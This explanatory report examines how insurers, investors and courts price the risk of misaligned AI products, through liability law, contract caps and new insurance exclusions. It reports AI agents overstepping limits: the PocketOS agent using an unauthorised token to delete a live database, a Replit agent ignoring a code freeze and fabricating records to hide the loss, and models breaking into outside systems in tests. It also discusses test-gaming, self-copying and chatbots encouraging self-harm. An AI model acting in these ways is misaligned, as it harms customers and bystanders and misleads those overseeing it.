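# How Investors and Insurers Price the Risk of an AI Company's Misaligned Products

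## What pricing a safety risk means and how to tell whether it happens

AI companies sell models that write software, answer customers and operate other firms' computer systems. When a model behaves in a way that neither its developer nor its users intended, it can destroy data, halt a business or injure someone. The cost may fall on the customer, on outsiders or on the developer, and through them on insurers, shareholders and lenders. Before any loss occurs, an insurer sets a premium, a shareholder decides what to pay for a share, and a lender sets an interest rate. They are pricing the risk if these terms change when the expected loss changes. Whether anyone prices the risk of unintended behaviour matters most for frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

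### Misalignment as a product risk

In April 2026, PocketOS, a start-up that sells software to car rental businesses, was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A coding agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Without asking for help, it searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. This also deleted the live database and its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but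 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, reported that the outage effectively halted some clients' businesses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and describes two ways this can happen. First, a developer may train the model towards an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, the model may generalize wrongly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. The coin example is more worrying for an insurer because the agent looked competent until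 its surroundings changed.

Definitions of misalignment differ on whether the model must know it is causing harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reserves the term for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and classes harm caused unknowingly as a mistake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, includes failures of understanding. Its example is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite orders to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover the loss. The wider definition is more practical for anyone who has to pay, since a lost database costs the same whatever the model knew. Under that definition, misalignment is a model pursuing goals or behaving in ways that its developer and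 users did not intend, as distinct from a person misusing it.

The misalignment label is still hard to apply. The OECD entry describes the PocketOS deletion as a misinterpretation, which sounds like a plain mistake. The reason to count it as misalignment is that the agent used a token nobody had given it for the task. Developers have trouble too. In July 2026 Anthropic described several break-ins by its models during security tests as closer to operational failures, but by September, after a fuller analysis, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. An insurer settling a claim would usually have much less evidence.

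### Other risks under the same name

Most figures on "AI risk" combine misalignment with other risks. The table shows how each kind of risk applies to a company like PocketOS or to the developer that supplies its model.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The model acts against its developer's and users' intentions | An agent deletes the database to get past an obstacle |
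| Misuse | A person directs the model to do harm | An angry employee orders the agent to delete the database |
| Ordinary error | The model does the assigned task badly | The agent miscalculates rental charges |
| Cyberattack | An outsider exploits a weakness in the system | A hacker hides instructions in a file that the agent reads |
| Copyright claim | The developer used protected work without permission | A photographer sues over pictures in the training data |
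| Investment risk | Spending on AI does not earn enough | The developer's data centres cost more than its sales bring in |

Shah and colleagues warn that many real cases will mix these kinds of risk, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it. The risks also need different remedies, and insurers have more trouble with some than with others. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect insurers always to struggle to price criminal misuse, much as they have with cyberattacks, because insurance cannot replace policing. Developers also report criminal misuse separately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers people who tried to use Claude for malicious activity, while the company assessed break-ins by its own models elsewhere.

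Lawsuit counts can mix safety risks with other legal risks, such as copyright. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites data showing that cumulative US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The same passage mentions a copyright suit by the New York Times and a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Only the second suit concerns a model's effect on a user. An insurer that raised its premiums because of the total might be responding mainly to copyright.

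Share prices have the same problem on a larger scale. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes puts computing power and energy first among Anthropic's hurdles, and says its profit margins must rise a lot to justify the expected valuation. He treats models "going rogue" as a real but separate operational risk, one that grows as agents gain access to more systems. A fall in an AI company's share price could come from any of these concerns.

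### Who bears the loss

PocketOS bore the first loss, through the outage and the recovery work. Insurers call damage to a policyholder's own business a first-party loss. The rental businesses suffered next. If one of them sued PocketOS, the claim would be a liability loss, and PocketOS might try to pass it on to Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. How much of it would reach the developer depends on contracts, the developer's assets and the law. Stan (2026) points out in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law has no clear answer yet for autonomous agents.

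Any of these companies may hold insurance. General liability insurance is standard business cover for claims by others of bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms. Errors and omissions insurance covers claims that a professional service or technology product failed and cost a client money, which is closer to what a stranded rental business would allege. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's leaders, and usually securities claims against the company itself, so it would matter if an incident sharply lowered the developer's share price and investors sued. Reinsurers take on part of the insurers' risk for a fee.

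Shareholders own what is left after a company has met its other obligations, so they bear whatever the developer pays and cannot recover. They can also lose money when no court awards damages, since Rolfes lists tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers alongside legal liability. Lenders are better protected because they collect the same interest whether the company does well or badly, and lose only if it fails to repay or the debt falls in value before it is due. An incident the size of the PocketOS outage should therefore make no difference to a large developer's credit spread, which is the extra interest it pays over a safe government bond.

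### Expected loss and four responses to it

The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose a developer has 100,000 business clients, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing $500,000 to a runaway agent. The expected loss per year is $50 per client, or $5 million across all of them. In a typical year, about ten clients would suffer an incident. An insurer covering everyone would need $5 million a year for claims, plus enough to cover its other costs, its profit and a margin for uncertainty.

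Now suppose the incidents are correlated, so that one defect in the model harms every client in the same week. The chance of this is 1 in 10,000 per year. Each client's expected loss is still $50 and the total is still $5 million, but the insurer now pays nothing in almost every year and $50 billion in a year when the defect occurs. This pattern is a real worry because many businesses rely on the same few models. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of deployments to three providers. A price based on the average loss would be the same whether or not the incidents were correlated, yet few insurers could survive a $50 billion loss. Insurance capacity, the largest loss insurers and reinsurers are able and willing to cover, therefore matters as well as the premium.

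A party that holds such a risk can charge for it, cap it, exclude it or ignore it. An insurer that charges for it asks each client for $50 plus a margin, or less if the client makes the agent wait for human approval before it deletes anything. Insurers cap their payments with policy limits, and software vendors cap their liability by contract. CSIS notes that vendors' caps pass the remaining risk to the businesses that deploy AI, and from them to consumers. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from a policy, often through an attached form called an endorsement. An insurer ignores the risk when it keeps selling an old policy that never mentions AI. This creates silent AI cover, which exists only because the policy neither grants nor excludes it.

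An insurer prices the risk only by charging for it. Caps and exclusions determine who bears the loss, and a client whose insurer excludes AI still faces the same 1 in 10,000 chance. An insurer that ignores the risk still pays the claims, but has collected no premium to cover them.

### Losses that stay out of the price

A company has a financial reason to prevent a loss only to the extent that the loss costs it money. An externality is a cost that a company causes but others bear. If an AI agent's failure costs rental businesses $1 million and the developer loses $100,000 in damages and cancelled contracts, an investor who values the developer correctly will count only the $100,000. The other $900,000 is an externality. It does not reduce the developer's profits, so it should not affect the share price.

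How much a company loses from an accident depends largely on whether the victims are its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers who know that a product is dangerous can pay less for it or buy elsewhere, so the seller can lose some revenue even without lawsuits. Third parties can't put the same pressure on the seller because they aren't buying the product. Trout's example of a third-party accident is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. Anthropic's 2026 incidents were milder, but they also affected third parties, because models under test entered the systems of organisations outside the tests. Liability law can reduce this externality by making the developer pay for such harm.

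A subtler version arises when a loss strikes everyone at once. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. In symbols, an agent with capacity A diverts the amount b that maximises

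m × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, f is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, and m is the expected share of profit that survives a common disaster. If the disaster has probability q and leaves a fraction ρ of income intact, then m = 1 − q + ρq. With a 5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves 80 percent of income, m is 0.99.

Prices discourage diversion to some extent in this model. When agents divert more, less useful AI work remains, so firms want fewer workers to go with it and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful work then earns more profit, which gives agents more reason to do it. But diversion across the whole economy also raises q. A higher q lowers the expected reward for useful work without changing the score on the unauthorised task, which gives agents more reason to divert.

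Investors in the model pay less for firms exposed to the disaster, but they take its probability as given because no single firm is large enough to change it. An owner who cuts diversion bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, so even a correct price for the danger gives no one a reason to reduce it. In Pinter's one-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can leave people better off, though a two-sector example gives the opposite result. The paper provides evidence about a mechanism but little about its size, because the parameter values came from asking AI models for plausible figures and the central values implied relatively little diversion.

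### Three tests

Three questions help to establish whether a price or a contract term reflects the risk of misalignment.

- The news test: does it move when safety news comes out?
- The comparison test: does it differ between safer and less safe developers?
- The incentive test: does it give the developer a reason to behave more safely?

The news test is the easiest to run but also the easiest to misread. A share price may fall on the day of an incident because the whole market fell or because of other news, such as an earnings report, so researchers have to separate out those effects. If the price doesn't move, investors may have ignored the incident, or they may have expected something like it and paid less for the share from the start.

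Passing the comparison test requires information that outsiders mostly lack. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, how the clients govern them, or whether the controls they describe exist. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose testing systems directly and basing premiums on the results. Even then, some of a developer's risk would remain because it depends on rivals. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a warning in Anthropic's share-sale documents about a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even one that Anthropic's own models did not cause. A careful developer can lose customers or face new rules because of a careless one, and a fall in the careful developer's share price would then be reasonable.

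To pass the incentive test, the price has to depend on something the developer controls. Trout argues that a premium encourages care to the extent that the insurer can see the care and adjusts the premium for it. Flat-rate cover discourages care because the policyholder has less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will pay for, a problem known as moral hazard. Financial incentives can also come from sources other than insurance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells AI to several competing businesses, where the AI lowers production costs but also causes costly accidents. In the model, both the provider and its customers may invest in safety purely for profit, and how much they invest depends on the structure of the market.

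A response can pass one test and fail another. Suppose that insurers read about runaway agents and add an AI exclusion to every general liability policy. The exclusion passes the news test because insurers reacted to the news, but it fails the comparison test because careful and careless companies lose the same cover. Its effect on incentives is mixed. A company without cover bears its own losses, so it has a strong reason to avoid them, at least up to the amount it could pay. But it cannot regain cover by improving its conduct.

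Disclosing a risk is different from pricing it. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States files a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and lists in it the risk factors that could make the investment lose value. A developer can add a warning about misalignment after an incident, or give a more detailed warning than a rival does, but neither costs it money unless investors then pay less for the shares or a court later holds the company to what it wrote.

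Shareholders can also vote on a proposal that asks a company to report on its AI risks or oversee them more closely. Such a vote concerns a single company and may follow directly from a safety failure there. Under a dual-class structure, however, the founders' shares carry more votes each than other investors' shares, so a proposal can win the support of most outside investors and still lose.

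## When the developer pays for its model's behaviour

An AI model has no money and can't be sued. To collect from the developer, a person harmed by a model must show that the company itself did something wrong or sold something defective. In the United States, most such claims fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a court can order compensation and varies by state.

### Negligence and product liability

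To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure. If the developer tested its model as thoroughly as a reasonable company would, it may owe nothing when a hidden flaw appears later. This limits negligence as a remedy for misalignment, which good testing can miss.

Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, however careful the seller was. The plaintiff still has to prove the defect, usually by showing that the design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that a safer design was practical. The second test comes close to negligence, because a court has to ask what the developer could reasonably have built instead.

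Product liability traditionally covers physical goods and leaves out services and ideas, so courts have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The leading case is Garcia v. Character Technologies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal court in Florida let the product claims proceed (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*). The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas in its messages. According to AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, the case also raised the theory that a model's supplier is liable as the maker of a component, which the court allowed against Google. This matters to frontier developers, whose models often run inside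 another company's product, as Claude ran inside Cursor when the agent deleted PocketOS's database.

The Garcia ruling came before any trial, at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, and other courts need not follow it. Much of the argument since then has been about whether a complaint concerns a system's design or the words it produced. The law firm K&L Gates notes in *AI Product Liability* (2026) that plaintiffs increasingly aim their complaints at guardrails, default settings and marketing. They can also cite the litigation over social media addiction, where a judge in March 2025 looked at how a feature functions rather than whether it is tangible, as McGuireWoods explains.

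Gavalas v. Google is apparently the first wrongful death suit over Google's Gemini chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's argument that the claims rest on the chatbot's output, and that holding the company liable for output raises free-speech problems. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, a position that National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses. If courts accept that description, plaintiffs would have to fall back on negligence.

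Legislatures have settled some of these questions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault. California's SB 243, which took effect at the same time, sets safety rules for companion chatbots. People injured by a violation can sue the operator for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

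A business harmed by a clearly defective product may still recover nothing in tort if its loss is purely financial. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally reject claims for lost income that doesn't result from injury or property damage. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of households from their homes. A rental firm that lost bookings in the PocketOS outage would face the same obstacle if it sued Anthropic. PocketOS itself could argue that its database was property, but courts disagree about whether data counts. Since misaligned agents mostly work on software, this rule could block more claims than the dispute over products.

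### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The best-known suits against a frontier developer over its model's behaviour concern people who harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. It also reports an allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help the Raines show that a safer design was practical.

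OpenAI's defence is that the boy's own misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defect and was a foreseeable result of it. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions.

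In February 2026, a California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), placed the Raines' suit in a coordinated proceeding, where one judge handles the questions the cases share. The proceeding began with twelve cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

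Lyons v. OpenAI, a separate case in federal court, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the judge refused to halt the case in favour of a related state suit, but the order dealt only with procedure.

The Garcia case ended without a verdict. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Insurers therefore have no public figure from these cases for estimating the cost of such a death, and no appeal court will use them to decide whether a chatbot is a product. More suits are likely. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that many law firms are setting up practices for AI suicide claims.

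Only some of this litigation concerns misalignment. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user because its training rewarded answers that users liked, it is misaligned, since users' approval is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted. OpenAI, however, argues that the Raine case is about misuse.

Misuse is even more prominent in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), the families allege that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter, and that OpenAI had flagged the account but failed to alert the authorities. Later complaints allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team's advice to report the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University,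 the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Damages in these cases might largely reflect how OpenAI handled dangerous users.

Developers also face claims over false statements and bad advice. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation suit against Google, whose Bard chatbot had allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault about him. AI Law Wiki lists a March 2026 suit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT.

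### Claims over autonomous agents

No court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to compensate anyone for an autonomous agent's actions. Claims about agents reached the courts in autumn 2026, after developers disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during tests. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, chiefly for making unfounded safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints also cover rogue agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of agents.

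Misalignment is central to a suit that four advocacy groups brought in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended and have no reliable way to control them. The groups want an injunction that would restrict what the companies do. California's Unfair Competition Law does not give private plaintiffs damages, so if the groups win, the developers could lose a lot of business without compensating any victim.

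A victim seeking compensation would have to sort out the roles of the developer that trained the model, the business that gave it access to a system, and the user who set the task. The business may be the easiest to sue. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812 because its website chatbot had given him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer made no claim against whoever had supplied the software. Anthropic has told investors that its legal exposure for rogue agents is uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026).

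### Contract terms that move losses to customers

Developers' contracts often cap what a customer can recover at the fees it paid over the previous year. A contract may also include an indemnity, which obliges one party to cover the other's costs when an outsider sues. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's commercial terms require the customer to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages when a claim arises from the customer's inputs or from use that breaks the rules. Anthropic's separate consumer terms give very limited recourse to people who act on inaccurate answers from Claude.

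Suppose a software company pays a developer $50,000 a year for an agent, and the agent destroys $2 million of the company's own records and injures a bystander, who wins $3 million from the developer. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the software company recovers at most $50,000 of its $2 million loss. The cap does not bind the bystander, who never signed the contract, so the developer must pay the full $3 million. It can recover that money from the software company only if the indemnity applies and the company has the money.

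An indemnity limited to the customer's inputs and rule-breaking would fit misalignment poorly, because an agent can misbehave even when the customer follows every rule. The developer and the customer would probably argue about whether the customer had given the agent too much access. Courts can also refuse to enforce some terms. California law, for example, does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its contract protections are uncertain, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

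### Harm larger than the company

A copyright settlement suggests how large a payout an AI developer can absorb. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and Judge William Alsup gave preliminary approval that September, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). The case concerned how the company obtained its training data, not how a model behaved. The sum was less than 1 percent of the $183 billion at which investors then valued Anthropic, and about 0.16 percent of the $965 billion valuation that Morningstar gave in 2026. At a hypothetical $10 million each, 50 chatbot death cases would cost OpenAI $500 million, a third of Anthropic's settlement.

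Liability works less well when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm worth $100 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The firm can lose only the $100 billion it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Shareholders do not have to make up the difference, because limited liability protects their other assets.

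The gap distorts the firm's decisions about safety. A precaution that costs $3 billion and halves the chance of disaster saves society $5 billion on average, but it saves the firm only $500 million, so a firm that cares only about profit will not pay for it. The firm's owners would also gain nothing from reducing the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, because the firm would go bankrupt either way.

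A higher valuation narrows the gap, but by less than the full increase in value, because a developer's value depends largely on its expected future sales. Those sales would probably collapse after a disaster of that size, just when victims tried to collect. Liability insurance could add to the money available, but only up to the policy's limit.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed charging developers for such risks in advance. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, when a developer caused limited harm but risked harm too large to pay for. For example, if an agent copied itself to outside servers and stole money before engineers shut it down, the developer would repay the victims and also pay damages for the risk that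 the engineers might have failed to stop it.

In the example of the $100 billion firm, the developer's expected loss falls $9 billion short of society's. Suppose the same carelessness creates a 30 percent chance of a near miss that does $100 million of damage. The punitive award D has to make up the shortfall on average:

0.3 × D = $9 billion, so D = $30 billion.

The $3 billion precaution now makes sense for the firm. If it halves the chances of both a near miss and a disaster, it saves the firm $4.5 billion in expected punitive damages and $500 million in expected disaster losses. This works only when near misses are fairly common, because if the chance of one were below 9 percent, the punitive award would have to exceed the firm's worth.

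Weil would also make developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, as the law already does for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition. The US Constitution is a further obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is 300 times the compensation. But in the earlier TXO v. Alliance (1993), the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the potential harm was much greater.

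Proof is a harder problem, because a plaintiff would have to persuade a court that an incident revealed a real chance of catastrophe, and estimate that chance without any past catastrophe to go by. Small differences in the estimate would change the award greatly. The example assumes a 1 percent chance of disaster. If the true chance were 0.1 percent, the right award would be $3 billion. If it were 10 percent, the right award would be $300 billion, which the firm could not pay.

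Poorly calibrated awards could also lead developers to prevent the wrong failures. A filter that halved the number of near misses but didn't reduce the catastrophic risk would save the firm $4.5 billion in expected damages, with almost no benefit to society. Weil proposes attaching the largest awards to the kinds of harm whose prevention also reduces the catastrophic risk, but courts would need to know which kinds those are. A developer facing a $30 billion award would also have a strong reason to hide a near miss that nobody outside the company had noticed.

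Insurers could help by inspecting developers before anything goes wrong, and Weil's plan includes compulsory liability insurance. But California and several other states forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, on the principle that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment. Unless legislatures lifted those bans, the developer would have to pay the $30 billion award from its assets, and its insurer would have no financial reason to help prevent it.

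## AI exclusions in general liability insurance

A business that owes damages over its AI system will probably check its general liability policy first. These policies cover bodily injury, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. Until recently, they rarely mentioned AI. In January 2026, standard exclusions became available for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code or other content. Each insurer can choose whether to add them to its policies.

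### How an insurer calculates a premium

Insurers start with expected claims when they set a general liability premium. Actuaries average several years of past claims from similar businesses, such as hotels, and adjust for trends such as rising medical costs. The insurer then multiplies the resulting rate by a measure of the client's size, often sales or payroll. At $3 per $1,000 of sales, a hotel with sales of $10 million would pay $30,000. Underwriters, who decide which clients to accept and on what terms, can adjust that figure, but the standard calculation doesn't depend on the hotel's AI systems. Past claims are also a poor guide to AI losses because so few have involved AI.

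The insurer then adds its expenses, such as agents' commissions and the cost of handling claims. Finally, it charges for capital, the money it holds so that it can still pay in a bad year. European Union rules define a bad year as one that occurs once in 200 years. Investors supply the capital and expect a return on it, so

premium = expected claims + expenses + r × K,

where K is the capital the insurer needs beyond expected claims and r is the return that investors require.

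Suppose 1,000 clients each face a 0.5 percent chance per year of a $20 million loss from an AI failure. About five will claim in an average year, so expected claims are $100 million. If the failures are independent, about 12 clients will claim in a 1-in-200 year, for $240 million. The insurer needs $140 million of capital beyond expected claims to cover such a year. At a return of 8 percent, that capital costs $11.2 million a year, or $11,200 per client. Adding $100,000 per client for expected claims and, say, $30,000 for expenses gives a premium of about $141,000.

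Now suppose that all 1,000 clients rely on the same model, and that there is the same 0.5 percent chance each year of a single fault that hits them all at once. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss is $20 billion. The extra capital costs about $1.6 billion a year, which raises the premium to about $1.7 million per client. Few businesses would pay that to insure against a loss that costs them $100,000 a year on average, and the insurer might not find investors willing to put up $20 billion.

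Insurers normally make their claims more predictable by signing more clients. When an insurer grows to 4,000 clients whose claims are independent, its 1-in-200-year loss falls from 2.4 times expected claims to 1.6 times. If the clients share a fault, that loss stays at 200 times expected claims and grows from $20 billion to $80 billion. Policy limits cap what each client can collect, but not how many clients claim in the same year.

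Most real risks probably lie between these extremes, where a 1-in-200 standard can understate the danger. Suppose a tenth of each client's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest is independent. Expected claims are again $100 million. The 1-in-200-year loss is about $220 million, slightly less than with no shared risk, but the insurer now has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of losing $20 billion.

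According to AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure*, the broker Aon says insurers can absorb a single $400 million loss, but not thousands of losses at once. Correlated losses can also arise within one business. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective goods, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

### What the three forms remove

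The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that insurers can adopt or adapt. Its forms underlie roughly 82 percent of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, so a new form can spread quickly. Three new ISO forms exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

| Form | Cover it amends | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
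|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | The main general liability policy | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | The main general liability policy | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed the text of all three exclusions. They are very short, and their effect depends almost entirely on one definition and one phrase. The definition covers any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". It gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the list is open-ended. The same definition appears in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48.

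The exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" AI, a phrase that in insurance law requires only a causal connection, so the AI need not be the sole or direct cause of the loss. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* gives an example from the insurance broker Gallagher, in which an AI-assisted drawing contains an error and the structure later fails. The insurer could refuse the claim even if an employee had checked and approved the drawing, or if a consultant had used AI and the builder never had. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), an analyst warns that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a later claim.

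Some insurers write their own exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one that excludes claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. This requires an even looser connection to AI than the ISO forms do, but it applies only when the policyholder used the AI. The ISO forms do not specify who used it, so a supplier's system is enough to trigger them.

The law limits how broadly an insurer can apply this wording. US courts generally read exclusions narrowly, make the insurer prove that one applies, and settle real ambiguities in the policyholder's favour. In many states, an insurer must also pay to defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management that no leading case has yet tested an AI exclusion.

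The exclusion can cost a business money even if nobody sues. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the gap in cover can affect whether a builder complies with its contracts and qualifies to bid for work.

### The forms applied to agents and other systems

The PocketOS outage would probably have fallen outside general liability insurance even without an AI exclusion. Since 2001 the standard ISO policy has stated that electronic data is not tangible property, so deleting a database is not property damage. The lost bookings are not bodily injury. The rental firms could argue that they lost the use of their cars, because the policy counts loss of use of tangible property as property damage. But a standard exclusion bars many such claims when a faulty product or service caused the loss and nothing was physically damaged. An AI exclusion such as CG 40 47 would give the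 insurer another reason to refuse the claim.

The result is different when an agent's behaviour leads to physical harm. Suppose a hotel uses a language-model agent to run its building systems, and the agent switches off a smoke alarm to stop repeated alerts. A fire breaks out and injures a guest, who sues. An ordinary general liability policy would cover the claim. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer could refuse it, even though the agent did not start the fire. With CG 40 48, the hotel would keep its cover because the claim is for bodily injury. If the guest also sued the company that sold the agent, CG 35 08 could exclude the claim from that company's product cover.

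Suppose the hotel instead has a trained classifier that sorts camera images into "smoke" and "no smoke", and it misses the fire. MoneyGeek reads the definition as leaving out older tools that only score or classify data. An insurer might reply that "no smoke" is a response, and the form uses the word "responses". If a court resolved the doubt in the policyholder's favour, it would order the insurer to pay. The vision system that Lyons describes might fall outside the exclusion in the same way, although it illustrates the kind of mass loss that worries insurers.

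The definition is therefore a poor test for misalignment. An agent that learned to go to the wrong place for a coin can be misaligned without producing any text, and its movements may or may not count as responses. Conversely, a language model that the hotel used only to sort images would still fall under the exclusion, which depends on whether the system can create content. The forms also treat misalignment, misuse and ordinary error alike. If OpenAI's general liability policy carried CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse the Raine family's claim whether the chatbot had misbehaved or the boy had misused it. For a developer whose whole business is generative AI, such a policy would mostly cover accidents like a visitor's fall at the office.

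### How many insurers use them

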